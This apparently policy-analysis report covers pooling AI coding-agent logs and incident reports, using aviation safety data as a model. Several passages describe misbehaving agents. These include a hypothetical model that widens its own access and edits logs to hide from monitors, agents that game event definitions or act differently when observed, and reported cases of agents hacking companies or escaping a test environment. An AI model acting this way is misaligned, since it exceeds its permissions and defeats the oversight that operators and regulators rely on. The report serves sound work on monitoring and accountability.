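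Airlines solve a similar problem with a map of each recorder's layout. Someone could write such maps for agents, but they would need frequent revision. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in every release of the standard from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the conventions still had no official release in late August 2026.

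Companies may also discard much of what they log. Vaughan suggests that teams keep a random 10% of their Codex telemetry for routine monitoring, because 50 engineers running several sessions a day produce a lot of data. Random sampling doesn't bias estimates of how often events happen, but if 20 serious events happened in a month, the company would probably keep records of about two.

### Who holds which part

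An airline holds the whole recording of a flight, but records of the coding agent's session could be spread across four companies, or fewer, since one company sometimes fills several roles.

A model's developer receives the text of each request it serves, and the model produces the instruction to use a tool. However, Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests to its public API (the interface that other companies' software uses) belong to the same session. It also can't tell whether an action happened, such as whether a customer's software executed a financial trade that the model ordered.

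A cloud host such as Amazon or Google may stand between the developer and the customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for these hosts to keep records and help enforce rules on AI. The hosts already know their customers and handle the requests, but monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring model training does.

The agent software can record the most about a session because it runs the tools and asks for approvals. Wang contrasts it with a gateway, a checkpoint through which a company routes its requests to AI models. A gateway can log the model, timing, cost and errors, but it misses any planning or tool use that happens locally. The software's maker doesn't necessarily receive the session details. Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, explains how deployers can send detailed logs to their own collector.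 These logs are separate from Anthropic's own operational telemetry.

The deployer, here the online shop, is the only one of the four likely to know what happened afterwards, such as whether staff had to restore the database from a backup. But it may have no log of the session. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 12 of 30 agents offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reached a limit. If the shop ran a downloadable model on its own computers, neither a developer nor a cloud host would have any record of the session.

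Unlike ASIAS, the organizers of an AI agent pool would have to choose between collecting data from developers and collecting it from deployers. Data from a few developers could cover a large share of agent activity, but those developers would often know little about whole sessions or their consequences. Deployers could supply those details, but the organizers would have to recruit thousands of them.

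### What developers can measure without reading conversations

Developers have begun to publish statistics about agents in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most relevant example, draws on two sources. It uses complete sessions from Claude Code, a single product that people use mostly for programming. It also uses public API activity from thousands of customers, though this data shows only isolated tool calls.

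Anthropic used its Claude model to examine 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the API, along with the surrounding text, and estimate how risky each call was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person was involved. No person read the underlying conversations. Software then grouped similar calls into clusters, such as retrieving patients' medical records or trading cryptocurrency. Anthropic left out any cluster with too few calls or customers.

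According to these estimates, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had a person involved in some way. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones.

In the Claude Code data, the median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem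 to have moved from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

These figures are useful but rough. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic also believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, though it can't confirm this from the tool calls.

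Later studies have used similar methods. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed use of OpenAI's Codex with an automated pipeline designed to protect privacy. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Another Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026.

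Developers can therefore already produce aggregate data from private records. But each company chooses what to measure and when to publish, so nobody can compare Anthropic's figures with OpenAI's to learn whose agents act more safely.

### Three events a pool could count

Figures on agent activity are comparable only if the events they count have agreed definitions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, gives some idea of what these events should cover. In 59% of the answers about when to give coding agents more autonomy, developers asked for limits on what agents can do, better visibility or a way to undo mistakes. The table lists three possible events along these lines.

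| Event | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved irreversible action | Actions nobody can undo that went ahead without a person's approval | 1,000 sessions |
| Unauthorised action | Tool calls that exceeded the agent's permissions and went ahead without the agent asking | 10,000 tool calls |
| Hasty approval | Approvals of high-impact actions in under two seconds | 100 requests for approval of such actions |

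The second event resembles the "false-autonomy rate" in *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), the fraction of unauthorised actions that an agent carries out without referring them to a person. A drawback for pooling is that this rate doesn't reflect how many unauthorised actions an agent completes. An agent that attempts two in a year and completes both has a rate of 100%, while one that attempts 1,000 and completes 500 has a rate of 50%. Dividing by all tool calls instead shows how often agents carry out unauthorised actions in ordinary use.

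The third event measures how well people supervise agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if supervisors approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. It recommends looking at how long people take to approve a proposal, how often they edit or reject one, and whether they notice one that is deliberately wrong.

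Approval often seems to be a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work in a mock environment and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The testers might have been more careful with their own files, and Anthropic was arguing for fewer approvals, but such a low figure casts doubt on any statistic that treats an approved action as safe. In the survey, developers who found supervision more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand.

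### Why flights are easier to count

Flight monitoring relies on known safe limits, such as the manufacturer's limit on landing force. Of the three proposed events, the unauthorised action is the closest match, because the deployer sets the agent's permissions in advance and software can check each call against them. But a bank that allows its agent very little may record more violations than a start-up that allows everything. A pool would need a short list of actions that every deployer counts as violations, such as using a password that nobody gave the agent.

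There is no such limit for deciding whether an action is irreversible. Deleting a customer database is minor and reversible if the shop has a backup from a minute ago, but disastrous and irreversible if it has none. Chan and colleagues propose infrastructure for rolling back agents' actions, which would also change which actions are reversible. The two-second limit for hasty approvals is also arbitrary, though analysts could adjust it by planting harmless but wrong requests and measuring how long people take when they notice the mistake.

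Aircraft recorders also measure the same basic quantities on every flight. Agent logs often lack the necessary information. Cowork logs the time of each permission decision, but its list of events doesn't include the request's appearance, so an analyst could only estimate how quickly the user responded. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) examined logs from four heavily used AI products. One had no usable tool-call field or turn count, so the researchers couldn't directly measure what the agent did between a user's messages.

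A flight has a clear beginning and end, but an agent's work can be divided into units in different ways. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that Claude Code sessions lasted 94 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, about twice Anthropic's figure for turns. Some agents monitor a mailbox indefinitely. Others split a task among multiple copies, which might count as one session or several.

The choice of unit changes the rate. The median coding session in the study of production logs contained 10 tool calls. Suppose that each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of API traffic, and that the calls are independent. The chance that a session contains at least one irreversible action is:

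1 − 0.992¹⁰ = 0.077, or about 8%

For a session of 100 calls, it is 55%. A company whose customers attempt longer tasks would look worse per session even if its agents were equally careful at each step. A pool should therefore publish rates both per session and per tool call.

A narrower denominator can also help. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents in chemistry, suggests dividing the number of required human checks by the number of "consequential workflow decisions". This excludes trivial steps such as opening a file, but someone has to judge which decisions are consequential.

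An AI agent also changes much faster than an airliner. On August 14, 2026, Claude Code began replacing most requests for human approval with an automated check in new sessions on several subscription plans. Suppose an agent takes 40 irreversible actions in every 1,000 sessions, and people approve 38 of them. The rate of irreversible actions without human approval is then 2 per 1,000 sessions. If an automated check takes over and approves all 40, the rate rises to 40 per 1,000, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The switch might even make the agent safer, since Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment by the company. Analysts can avoid this false alarm by separately counting actions approved by a person, actions approved by an automated check, actions approved by a standing rule and actions with no approval.

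Even before August, approval had become less common than the default settings suggested, with 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions starting with permission checks bypassed. The mix of users also changes, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Newer users approve more actions one at a time, so an influx of them can make an agent look more closely supervised even if no user's behavior has changed.

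Airlines compare flights by the same type of aircraft, and a pool could similarly group agents by model, software version and degree of autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code used to run it, without running the agent. But each new version starts with no history, and developers may replace it before there are enough sessions to estimate how often a rare event occurs.

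The unauthorised action seems the best of the three events to start with. The limit it breaches is set before the session begins, and software can count it without reading much text. This count would miss destructive actions that the deployer had permitted, such as an agent with full access deleting a database, so the pool would eventually need the first event as well.

### Private text, and models that notice the recorder

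Commands given to an AI agent can identify people, unlike a flight measurement such as an airspeed of 165 knots. A command to delete Maria Lopez's medical record names her and may also reveal which hospital she attended. Removing names isn't enough, because an instruction about a merger or a rare disease can identify the people involved without naming them.

Leaving out prompts and commands reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Cowork's logs always include the user's email address, so a deployer that doesn't want to keep the address has to filter it out. The logs also include the names of the folders the user selected, and a law firm might name a folder after a client. The default settings create another problem for a pool because they omit the command, and without it an analyst often can't tell whether an action was irreversible.

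One solution is for the deployer's own software to read each command, assign it a label such as "irreversible, approved by a person" and send only daily counts of each label to the pool. ASIAS began in much the same way. However, nobody outside the deployer could check the labels. Anthropic's study had a similar limitation, because privacy rules prevented its own researchers from inspecting the conversations that Claude had classified.

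A model, like a pilot, can also detect signs of observation and may behave differently as a result. When Alaska Airlines showed its pilots how often they broke a speed limit, the improvement was real because the recorders covered ordinary flights. A log of every agent session would similarly measure real behaviour, even if the model detected the logging. The records are more likely to mislead if only some sessions are logged and the model can tell which ones.

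A model might also cause the same harm without triggering the event. If the pool counted deletions, an agent could replace a file's contents with blanks. Developers might accidentally train a model to do this by rewarding it for a low event rate. Independent software should therefore write the log where the agent can't alter it, and analysts should regularly check sessions without events for harm that the definitions missed. Airlines similarly test new definitions on flights with known problems.

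### Three companies and one total

Suppose the definitions work and three AI developers agree to pool their figures. In one month, the first reports 9,000 events, the second 800 and the third 200. A neutral third party publishes only the total, 10,000.

The second company can subtract its own 800 events from the total and learn that the other two had 9,200 between them. If it knows that the third company is small, it can estimate the first company's count at 9,200, which is only about 2% too high. The third company can subtract its 200 and get 9,800, which is about 9% too high. If the two small companies share their counts with each other, they can work out the first company's count exactly.

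This example meets the minimum of three companies that PARTS sets for its studies of cars, but it still fails because one company is much larger than the others. With over 200 operators, ASIAS can usually hide a member in a national total. A pool of a few large AI developers doesn't have enough members to rely on this.

Publishing a rate instead of a count may not hide each company's figures. If outsiders can estimate how many sessions each company runs, they can turn a pooled rate back into a total and subtract. The keeper could instead publish the simple average of the three companies' rates, which gives each company equal weight. No member could then work out another's rate without more information. But a company with 1,000 sessions would affect the average as much as one with 10 million, so the average wouldn't describe the typical session. The median would protect the companies less,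 because with three companies it is always the exact rate of one of them.

### When to withhold a total

Government statisticians face the same problem when they report sales for an industry with one dominant firm. They use two common tests to decide whether a total is safe to publish.

The dominance rule withholds a total if the largest one or few contributors account for more than a set share of it. If the limit for one company is 75%, the keeper can't publish the total of 10,000, because the first company accounts for 90%. The rule is simple, but it doesn't allow for what the other contributors know. If the three companies had 7,000, 2,990 and 10 events, the largest would have only 70% of the total, so the keeper could publish it. The second company could then subtract its own 2,990 and estimate the first company's count at 7,010, which is only 10 too high.

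The p-percent rule tests for this directly. It withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. The statistician subtracts the two largest figures from the total and checks whether what remains is big enough to hide the largest one:

total − largest − second largest ≥ (p ÷ 100) × largest

In the original example, the remainder is 200. If p is 10, the remainder must be at least 900, so the keeper withholds the total. If p is 2, the minimum is 180, and the keeper can publish the total. Some statistical offices keep p secret because a competitor who knew it could narrow its estimate. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those offices have applied the rule properly.

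Both rules leave published figures exact but keep some figures from the public. Often the keeper must also withhold a second figure to protect the first. If it hides the 10,000 events for coding agents but publishes 4,000 for customer service agents and 14,000 for both, anyone can work out the hidden number by subtraction. The keeper could merge categories until they pass the rules, but that can hide a problem, as airport-wide rates did for helicopters near Washington. Recruiting more members would work better. With p at 10, the companies outside the top two would need at least 900 events between them. Anthropic's minimum cluster sizes cause a similar loss, because a dangerous use that only two customers have tried won't appear in its results.

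### Adding noise

The keeper could instead publish a total that is slightly wrong on purpose. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to decide how much random error, or noise, to add. It limits how much any one contributor can change the probability of a published result:

probability of a result with the contributor ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without them

The inequality must hold in both directions and for every possible result. A smaller ε (epsilon) protects contributors better but requires more noise. If ε is 1, including a contributor can make a result at most about 2.7 times more or less likely.

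The amount of noise also depends on whom the keeper wants to protect. If each session can add at most one event to the count, a standard type of noise called Laplace noise can protect one session at ε = 1 with an average error of only about one event. The published total might be 10,002. This hides whether a particular user's session was in the data, but the second company can still estimate the first company's count at about 9,200.

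To hide a whole company, the noise has to be about as large as the company's possible contribution. If a company could have up to 10,000 events, the average error would also be 10,000, and the total would be useless. A compromise is to hide differences of up to 900 events, a tenth of the first company's count. The average error would then be 900, or 9% of the total, and the error would exceed 2,700 in about one month out of 20. The pooled total could still show a doubling of the rate, but probably not a 10% improvement.

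Repeated publication weakens the protection. If the keeper adds fresh noise to the same figure 100 times, a competitor can average the answers and reduce the random error by a factor of 10. The keeper therefore has to limit the total number of answers, which is a problem for a system meant to publish monthly trends and answer analysts' questions. Participants also have to trust the keeper with their exact figures, unless they each add noise before submitting them. But if three participants each added as much noise as the keeper would have, the typical error in the total would be about 1.7 times larger.

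### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Secure computation lets companies calculate a joint result without showing their figures to each other or to a keeper. In the simplest version, each of three companies splits its count into three random pieces that add up to the count, keeps one piece, and sends one to each of the others. The pieces can be negative, so a single piece reveals almost nothing about the count. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single piece reveals nothing.

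| | Piece held by the first company | Piece held by the second | Piece held by the third | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 4,100 | 12,300 | −7,400 | 9,000 |
| Second company | −2,500 | 900 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Third company | 6,000 | −8,800 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Sum | 7,600 | 4,400 | −2,000 | 10,000 |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums add up to 10,000, the exact total, but no company has seen another's count.

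This method removes the need to trust a keeper with the data, but the second company can still subtract its own 800 from the total. The companies would have to combine it with one of the other methods, for example by running the p-percent test inside the calculation and revealing the total only if it passes, or by adding noise to the total before revealing it.

Secure computation also makes errors harder to find. If the third company had 2,000 events but entered 200, by mistake or on purpose, the computation would run correctly and still produce a wrong total. MITRE can apply one definition to every airline's records and recheck those records when a result looks odd. A pool that received only encrypted or divided counts would depend on each company to apply the definition correctly, and outside auditors might need to check the companies' logs.

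## What confidentiality do AI companies' safety reports have now?

A company that counted its agents' unauthorised actions would create a record that a regulator, a journalist or an opposing lawyer might want. Airlines faced the same risks, and American law protects them well from regulators and journalists. AI companies have good protection only from journalists. California and New York exempt developers' incident reports from public records requests, but neither state stops officials from using a report against the company that filed it, or gives the company a privilege to withhold it in court.

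The table compares how these two state laws and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treat reports of serious incidents from developers of the most advanced models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code) |
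| Automatic exemption from public records requests | Yes | Yes | No, but exceptions protect commercial interests |
| Ban on use in enforcement | No | No | No |
| Privilege in lawsuits | No | No | No |
| Yearly anonymised summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Not required |

### When a developer has to report

California's SB 53, which dates from September 2025, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports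 that Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting.

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. Three involve actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

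The fourth category on California's list covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. The list was once broader, but lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly.

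The reported deletion of a live database by a coding agent on Replit would not come close to qualifying, and neither would most of the failures that a pool of agent data might include.

The required report is also brief and provides far less information than an airline gets from the recording of one unstable approach. It includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

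Large developers must also submit summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The California emergency office (Cal OES) has a page for people filing reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to a portal that accepts both these summaries and incident reports confidentially. Members of the public can also use the portal.

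### Secrecy for a different reason

Congress let the FAA withhold airlines' data mainly because publication would discourage airlines from volunteering it. That argument doesn't work as well in California, where developers have to report. The legislature instead justified the exemption on the grounds that reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a sensible reason to hide how someone stole a model but a weaker one for hiding how often agents exceed their permissions, so lawmakers who wanted to protect routine statistics would probably need to make the aviation argument as well.

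Both states let officials share the reports. California officials can send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. In New York, the receiving office must consider sending them to the attorney general. The exemptions apply to state records laws, so if a federal agency received a copy, the federal Freedom of Information Act would govern public access to it. Congress closed a similar gap for airlines in 2024.

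New York's exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, section 1422 requires the regular summaries of internal risk, but the exemption refers to assessments under section 1421. The legislature almost certainly meant to protect the summaries, and a court would probably read the law that way, but a requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

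### A yearly summary of very few incidents

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. An earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to publish a summary of both incidents and whistleblower reports, according to a 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the final law, the attorney general summarizes only the whistleblower reports. Both offices must send their summaries to the legislature and the governor, but the law does not expressly require publication.

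These summaries may be hard to anonymise. Few companies train models of this size, and few incidents are likely to meet the definition. If Cal OES described a single case in which a model deceived its developer, people in the industry might guess which company was involved. Unlike PARTS, neither state requires data from a minimum number of companies, but both tell officials to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Officials could comply most easily by publishing little more than a count.

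The count would also have no denominator, because neither law asks developers how many sessions their models ran.

### What happens after a company reports

Suppose a developer's staff use an unreleased model to maintain the company's servers. The model gives itself wider access and edits the logs to hide this from the people who monitor it. The developer decides the incident qualifies for reporting and tells Cal OES within 15 days.

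A journalist can't get the report through a state records request, but SB 53 doesn't prevent the attorney general from using it. The law sets no fine for the incident itself, but it allows a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. The report might show, for example, that the company skipped a review of the model's access that the framework promised. New York allows up to $3 million for repeated violations.

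Failing to report is a violation too, so a large developer risks a penalty whether or not it reports. But it may consider silence safer if it thinks nobody will find out. Smaller developers that train models above the threshold must also report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for not reporting.

The FAA's 2001 enforcement rule spares airlines this dilemma, but an AI developer has no such promise, even for an honest mistake.

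If the same incident damaged a customer's business, the customer's lawyers could ask the developer for its copy of the report and the logs behind it, because the exemptions cover only the government's copies. New York's law gives private parties no new right to sue over violations, but both laws leave existing remedies in place, so the customer could still sue for negligence. The developer would be in much the same position as Colgan Air, which had to hand over its pilots' reports.

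California bars AI developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules are designed for someone who accuses the company. An engineer who wants to admit giving an agent too much access gets much less protection from them than a pilot gets from an ASAP program, unless the mistake was dangerous enough to meet the legal test.

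### Europe's wider definition

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act also defines a serious incident more broadly, to include a single death, serious damage to property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

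A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They also give the AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

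Officials must keep trade secrets and other confidential information private, but this duty does not prevent them from using it in inspections, investigations or legal proceedings. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anyone in the EU can request the Commission's documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

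Lawsuits may become a greater concern for developers. Revised EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after December 8, 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. Claimants could start by asking for incident reports.

Europe's aviation law goes further in protecting the people who report, but the AI Act did not extend that protection to developers' incident reports.

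### Bills in Congress

Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to replace the state laws with a federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on their first draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft included incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

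In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would receive incident reports, write the detailed rules, and license the private organisations that audit developers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The under secretary would have 180 days to set up a confidential reporting channel, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary, *HR9925* (2026). Assessment reports and their supporting material would be exempt from federal public records requests.

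*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four types of incident require no harm, compared with one of four in California. Companies would therefore have to report more near misses. They would have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the earlier draft's 15 days. The commentary also criticises the new bill for dropping the whistleblower protections, since employees who used the reporting channel might lose their jobs.

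A confidential channel would help keep reports from the public. But the official who received them would also write and oversee the rules, much as the FAA did in 1975, when pilots ignored its reporting program. Unlike those pilots, developers could not legally stay silent, but they could still write as little as possible.

Another member of Congress, Moran, favoured a separate bill on incident reporting because it might attract more bipartisan support, PYMNTS reported in June. On June 25 a House Republican introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's page on the bill (2026). Supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027.

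### What competitors may tell each other

AI companies also exchange some safety information voluntarily. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to do so. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. It resembles the airlines' InfoShare meetings more than it resembles ASIAS, because members warn each other about particular dangers but the agreement doesn't create a pool of records from which a third party could calculate rates.

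The American law closest to aviation's protections is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies share signs of an attack, and ways to defend against it, without risking antitrust liability, as Roll Call notes. The law also exempts what they give the government from public records requests, and federal and state agencies may not use the information to regulate the lawful activities of the company that supplied it. Nobody can sue a company for sharing information in line with the law, though customers can still sue over the attack itself.

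If criminals hid instructions on a web page that caused AI agents to send them passwords, a developer could probably share the page's address and the method of attack under this law. But a monthly count of files that agents deleted without approval would probably get no protection, because it doesn't describe an attack. A pool of ordinary agent records would need a new law or a broader version of this one.

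The existing law is also unreliable. It expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it through temporary extensions, one of which ran until the end of September 2026. Protection after that date depends on further renewals. Roll Call reported in June that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped block a long-term renewal. The Great American AI Act would have extended the law through fiscal 2035. Airlines' ASAP programs had a similar weakness when they needed renewal every two years.

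### Borrowing from NASA, or from insurers

Some proposals would bring AI reporting closer to aviation's model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include insurers and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run the database, which would be modelled on NASA's ASRS.

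NIST seems a good choice because, like NASA, it does not regulate the companies that would report to it. However, it is part of the Department of Commerce, which would also contain the main AI regulator if the FRONTIER Act became law. NIST would then be less independent of the regulator than NASA is of the FAA. A written promise that reports would not reach the under secretary might matter as much as the choice of agency.

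*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also proposes that insurers build a shared database of public incidents and their customers' private ones. Insurers have a practical reason to cooperate, because AI changes so fast that an insurer's private data soon loses its value. They could also get more detail than California does by requiring a forensic report before settling a major claim.

Such a database would create a fourth risk, which airlines don't face in ASIAS. An insurer that learns of a company's failures can raise its premium or refuse to cover it. That might encourage companies to make their agents safer, but it also gives them a reason to hide near misses that would never lead to a claim. The pool would need a rule about whether insurers could use a customer's voluntary reports to set that customer's premium.

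*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested and SB 53 cites, recommends reporting systems for harm that occurs after a model's release. Regulators would use the incident reports to address risks under their existing powers and to find gaps where they need new ones. This approach makes sense for a death or a major theft, when the public reasonably expects officials to act. But it is almost the opposite of the FAA's bargain with airlines, which persuaded them to share records of flights on which nothing went wrong.

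### Who collects records of ordinary sessions?

Almost all these channels carry incidents, threats or assessments of risk. Developers file California's quarterly summaries whether or not anything has gone wrong, but the summaries describe a developer's judgement about its internal use of models, and the law doesn't require counts of what the models did. Ansari compared three sets of rules based on training compute, from the EU, Britain and a revoked American executive order, and found a similar gap. None attached a duty to inference, which means running a model after training.

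Other parts of the EU AI Act come closer to flight data monitoring. "High-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must automatically log events. Developers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask for access. Developers must also collect and analyse data on how these systems perform in use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Each company would have something like a flight recorder and a monitoring program, but there would be no shared pool of data. Many agents, including ordinary coding assistants, would fall outside the high-risk category.

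Insurers might collect routine data sooner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers work with model developers to track how much policyholders use AI, which would supply the missing denominator. Insurers would use the data to set prices, so policyholders would have to agree to let their own insurer monitor them.

New York could also ask for such data without a new law. Its AI office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and these might include monthly counts of sessions and unauthorised actions. But the RAISE Act exempts only three kinds of document from public records requests: incident reports, assessments of internal risk, and reports the office sends to another agency. Unless the office passed the figures on in this way, developers would have to rely on the state's general protection for trade secrets.

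## Should agent data go to the public, a regulator or a neutral keeper?

Existing laws don't require AI companies to report how often their agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use, so whoever sets up a system to collect that figure can still choose who sees it. Each company could publish its own figure, file it confidentially with a regulator, or send it to a neutral keeper that releases only industry-wide totals.

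Suppose six developers each log 10 million tool calls in a month. Five of them record 2,000 unauthorised actions each, or 2 per 10,000 calls. The sixth, an invented company called Larkfield, records 20,000, or 20 per 10,000. Together they record 30,000 in 60 million calls, or 5 per 10,000.

| | Each company publishes | Each company files with a regulator | A neutral keeper publishes totals |
|---|---|---|---|
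| Who learns Larkfield's rate | Everyone | The regulator | The keeper |
| What the public learns | Six separate rates | Whatever the regulator releases | The pooled rate of 5 |
| Who can act | Customers, investors, lawyers and regulators | The regulator | Mainly Larkfield itself |
| What companies would probably withhold | Doubtful cases, and any figure the law doesn't require | Explanations that might prove a violation | Details that might help competitors |
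| Likely result for Larkfield | Lost customers, or a narrower definition of the event | An investigation or a penalty | A private warning |

Larkfield would get a clear private warning from the pooled data, because it could subtract its own figures from the total and find that the other five companies average 2, a tenth of its rate. Customers would see only the pooled rate of 5, which is two and a half times the other five companies' average and a quarter of Larkfield's rate, so those who might want to avoid Larkfield couldn't identify it.

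### Publishing each company's figures

Publication would give Larkfield a commercial reason to make its agents safer, but also a reason to count fewer violations. If it widened its agents' permissions, fewer actions would exceed them, and its published violation rate would fall even though the agents had become more dangerous.

Companies have been slow to share bad news about agents when they could choose when to do so. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when a newspaper asked for comment. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

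Some companies may prefer not to have the figures. According to a note on the AI Incident Database website, product liability for software may make it harder for companies to collect incident data. Many collect user complaints and bug reports instead, without calling them incidents or harm. Those records could contain much of the same information, but a rule requiring companies to publish "incidents" might miss them.

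Publicity may also put less pressure on companies than expected. Richards and colleagues found that since the AI Incident Database began recording official responses from developers and deployers, only 5.8% of new incidents had received one. Companies were no more likely to be held to account when the responsible party was easy to identify. These incidents came from news stories, though, and a company might find it harder to ignore a monthly table of comparable rates.

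### Filing with a regulator

A regulator could do more with the same figures than customers can. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a regulator with strong powers over incidents that threaten national security. A company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then demand the information it needed to investigate, and order all relevant AI providers to change their safety procedures. Such an agency could make Larkfield restrict its agents and make the other five companies fix the same weakness.

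Companies would write their reports with that power in mind. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether the law required it to. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The investigation may well be justified, but it might lead another company that is unsure of its legal duty to say nothing.

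A candid report is risky for a company because it may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this information could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

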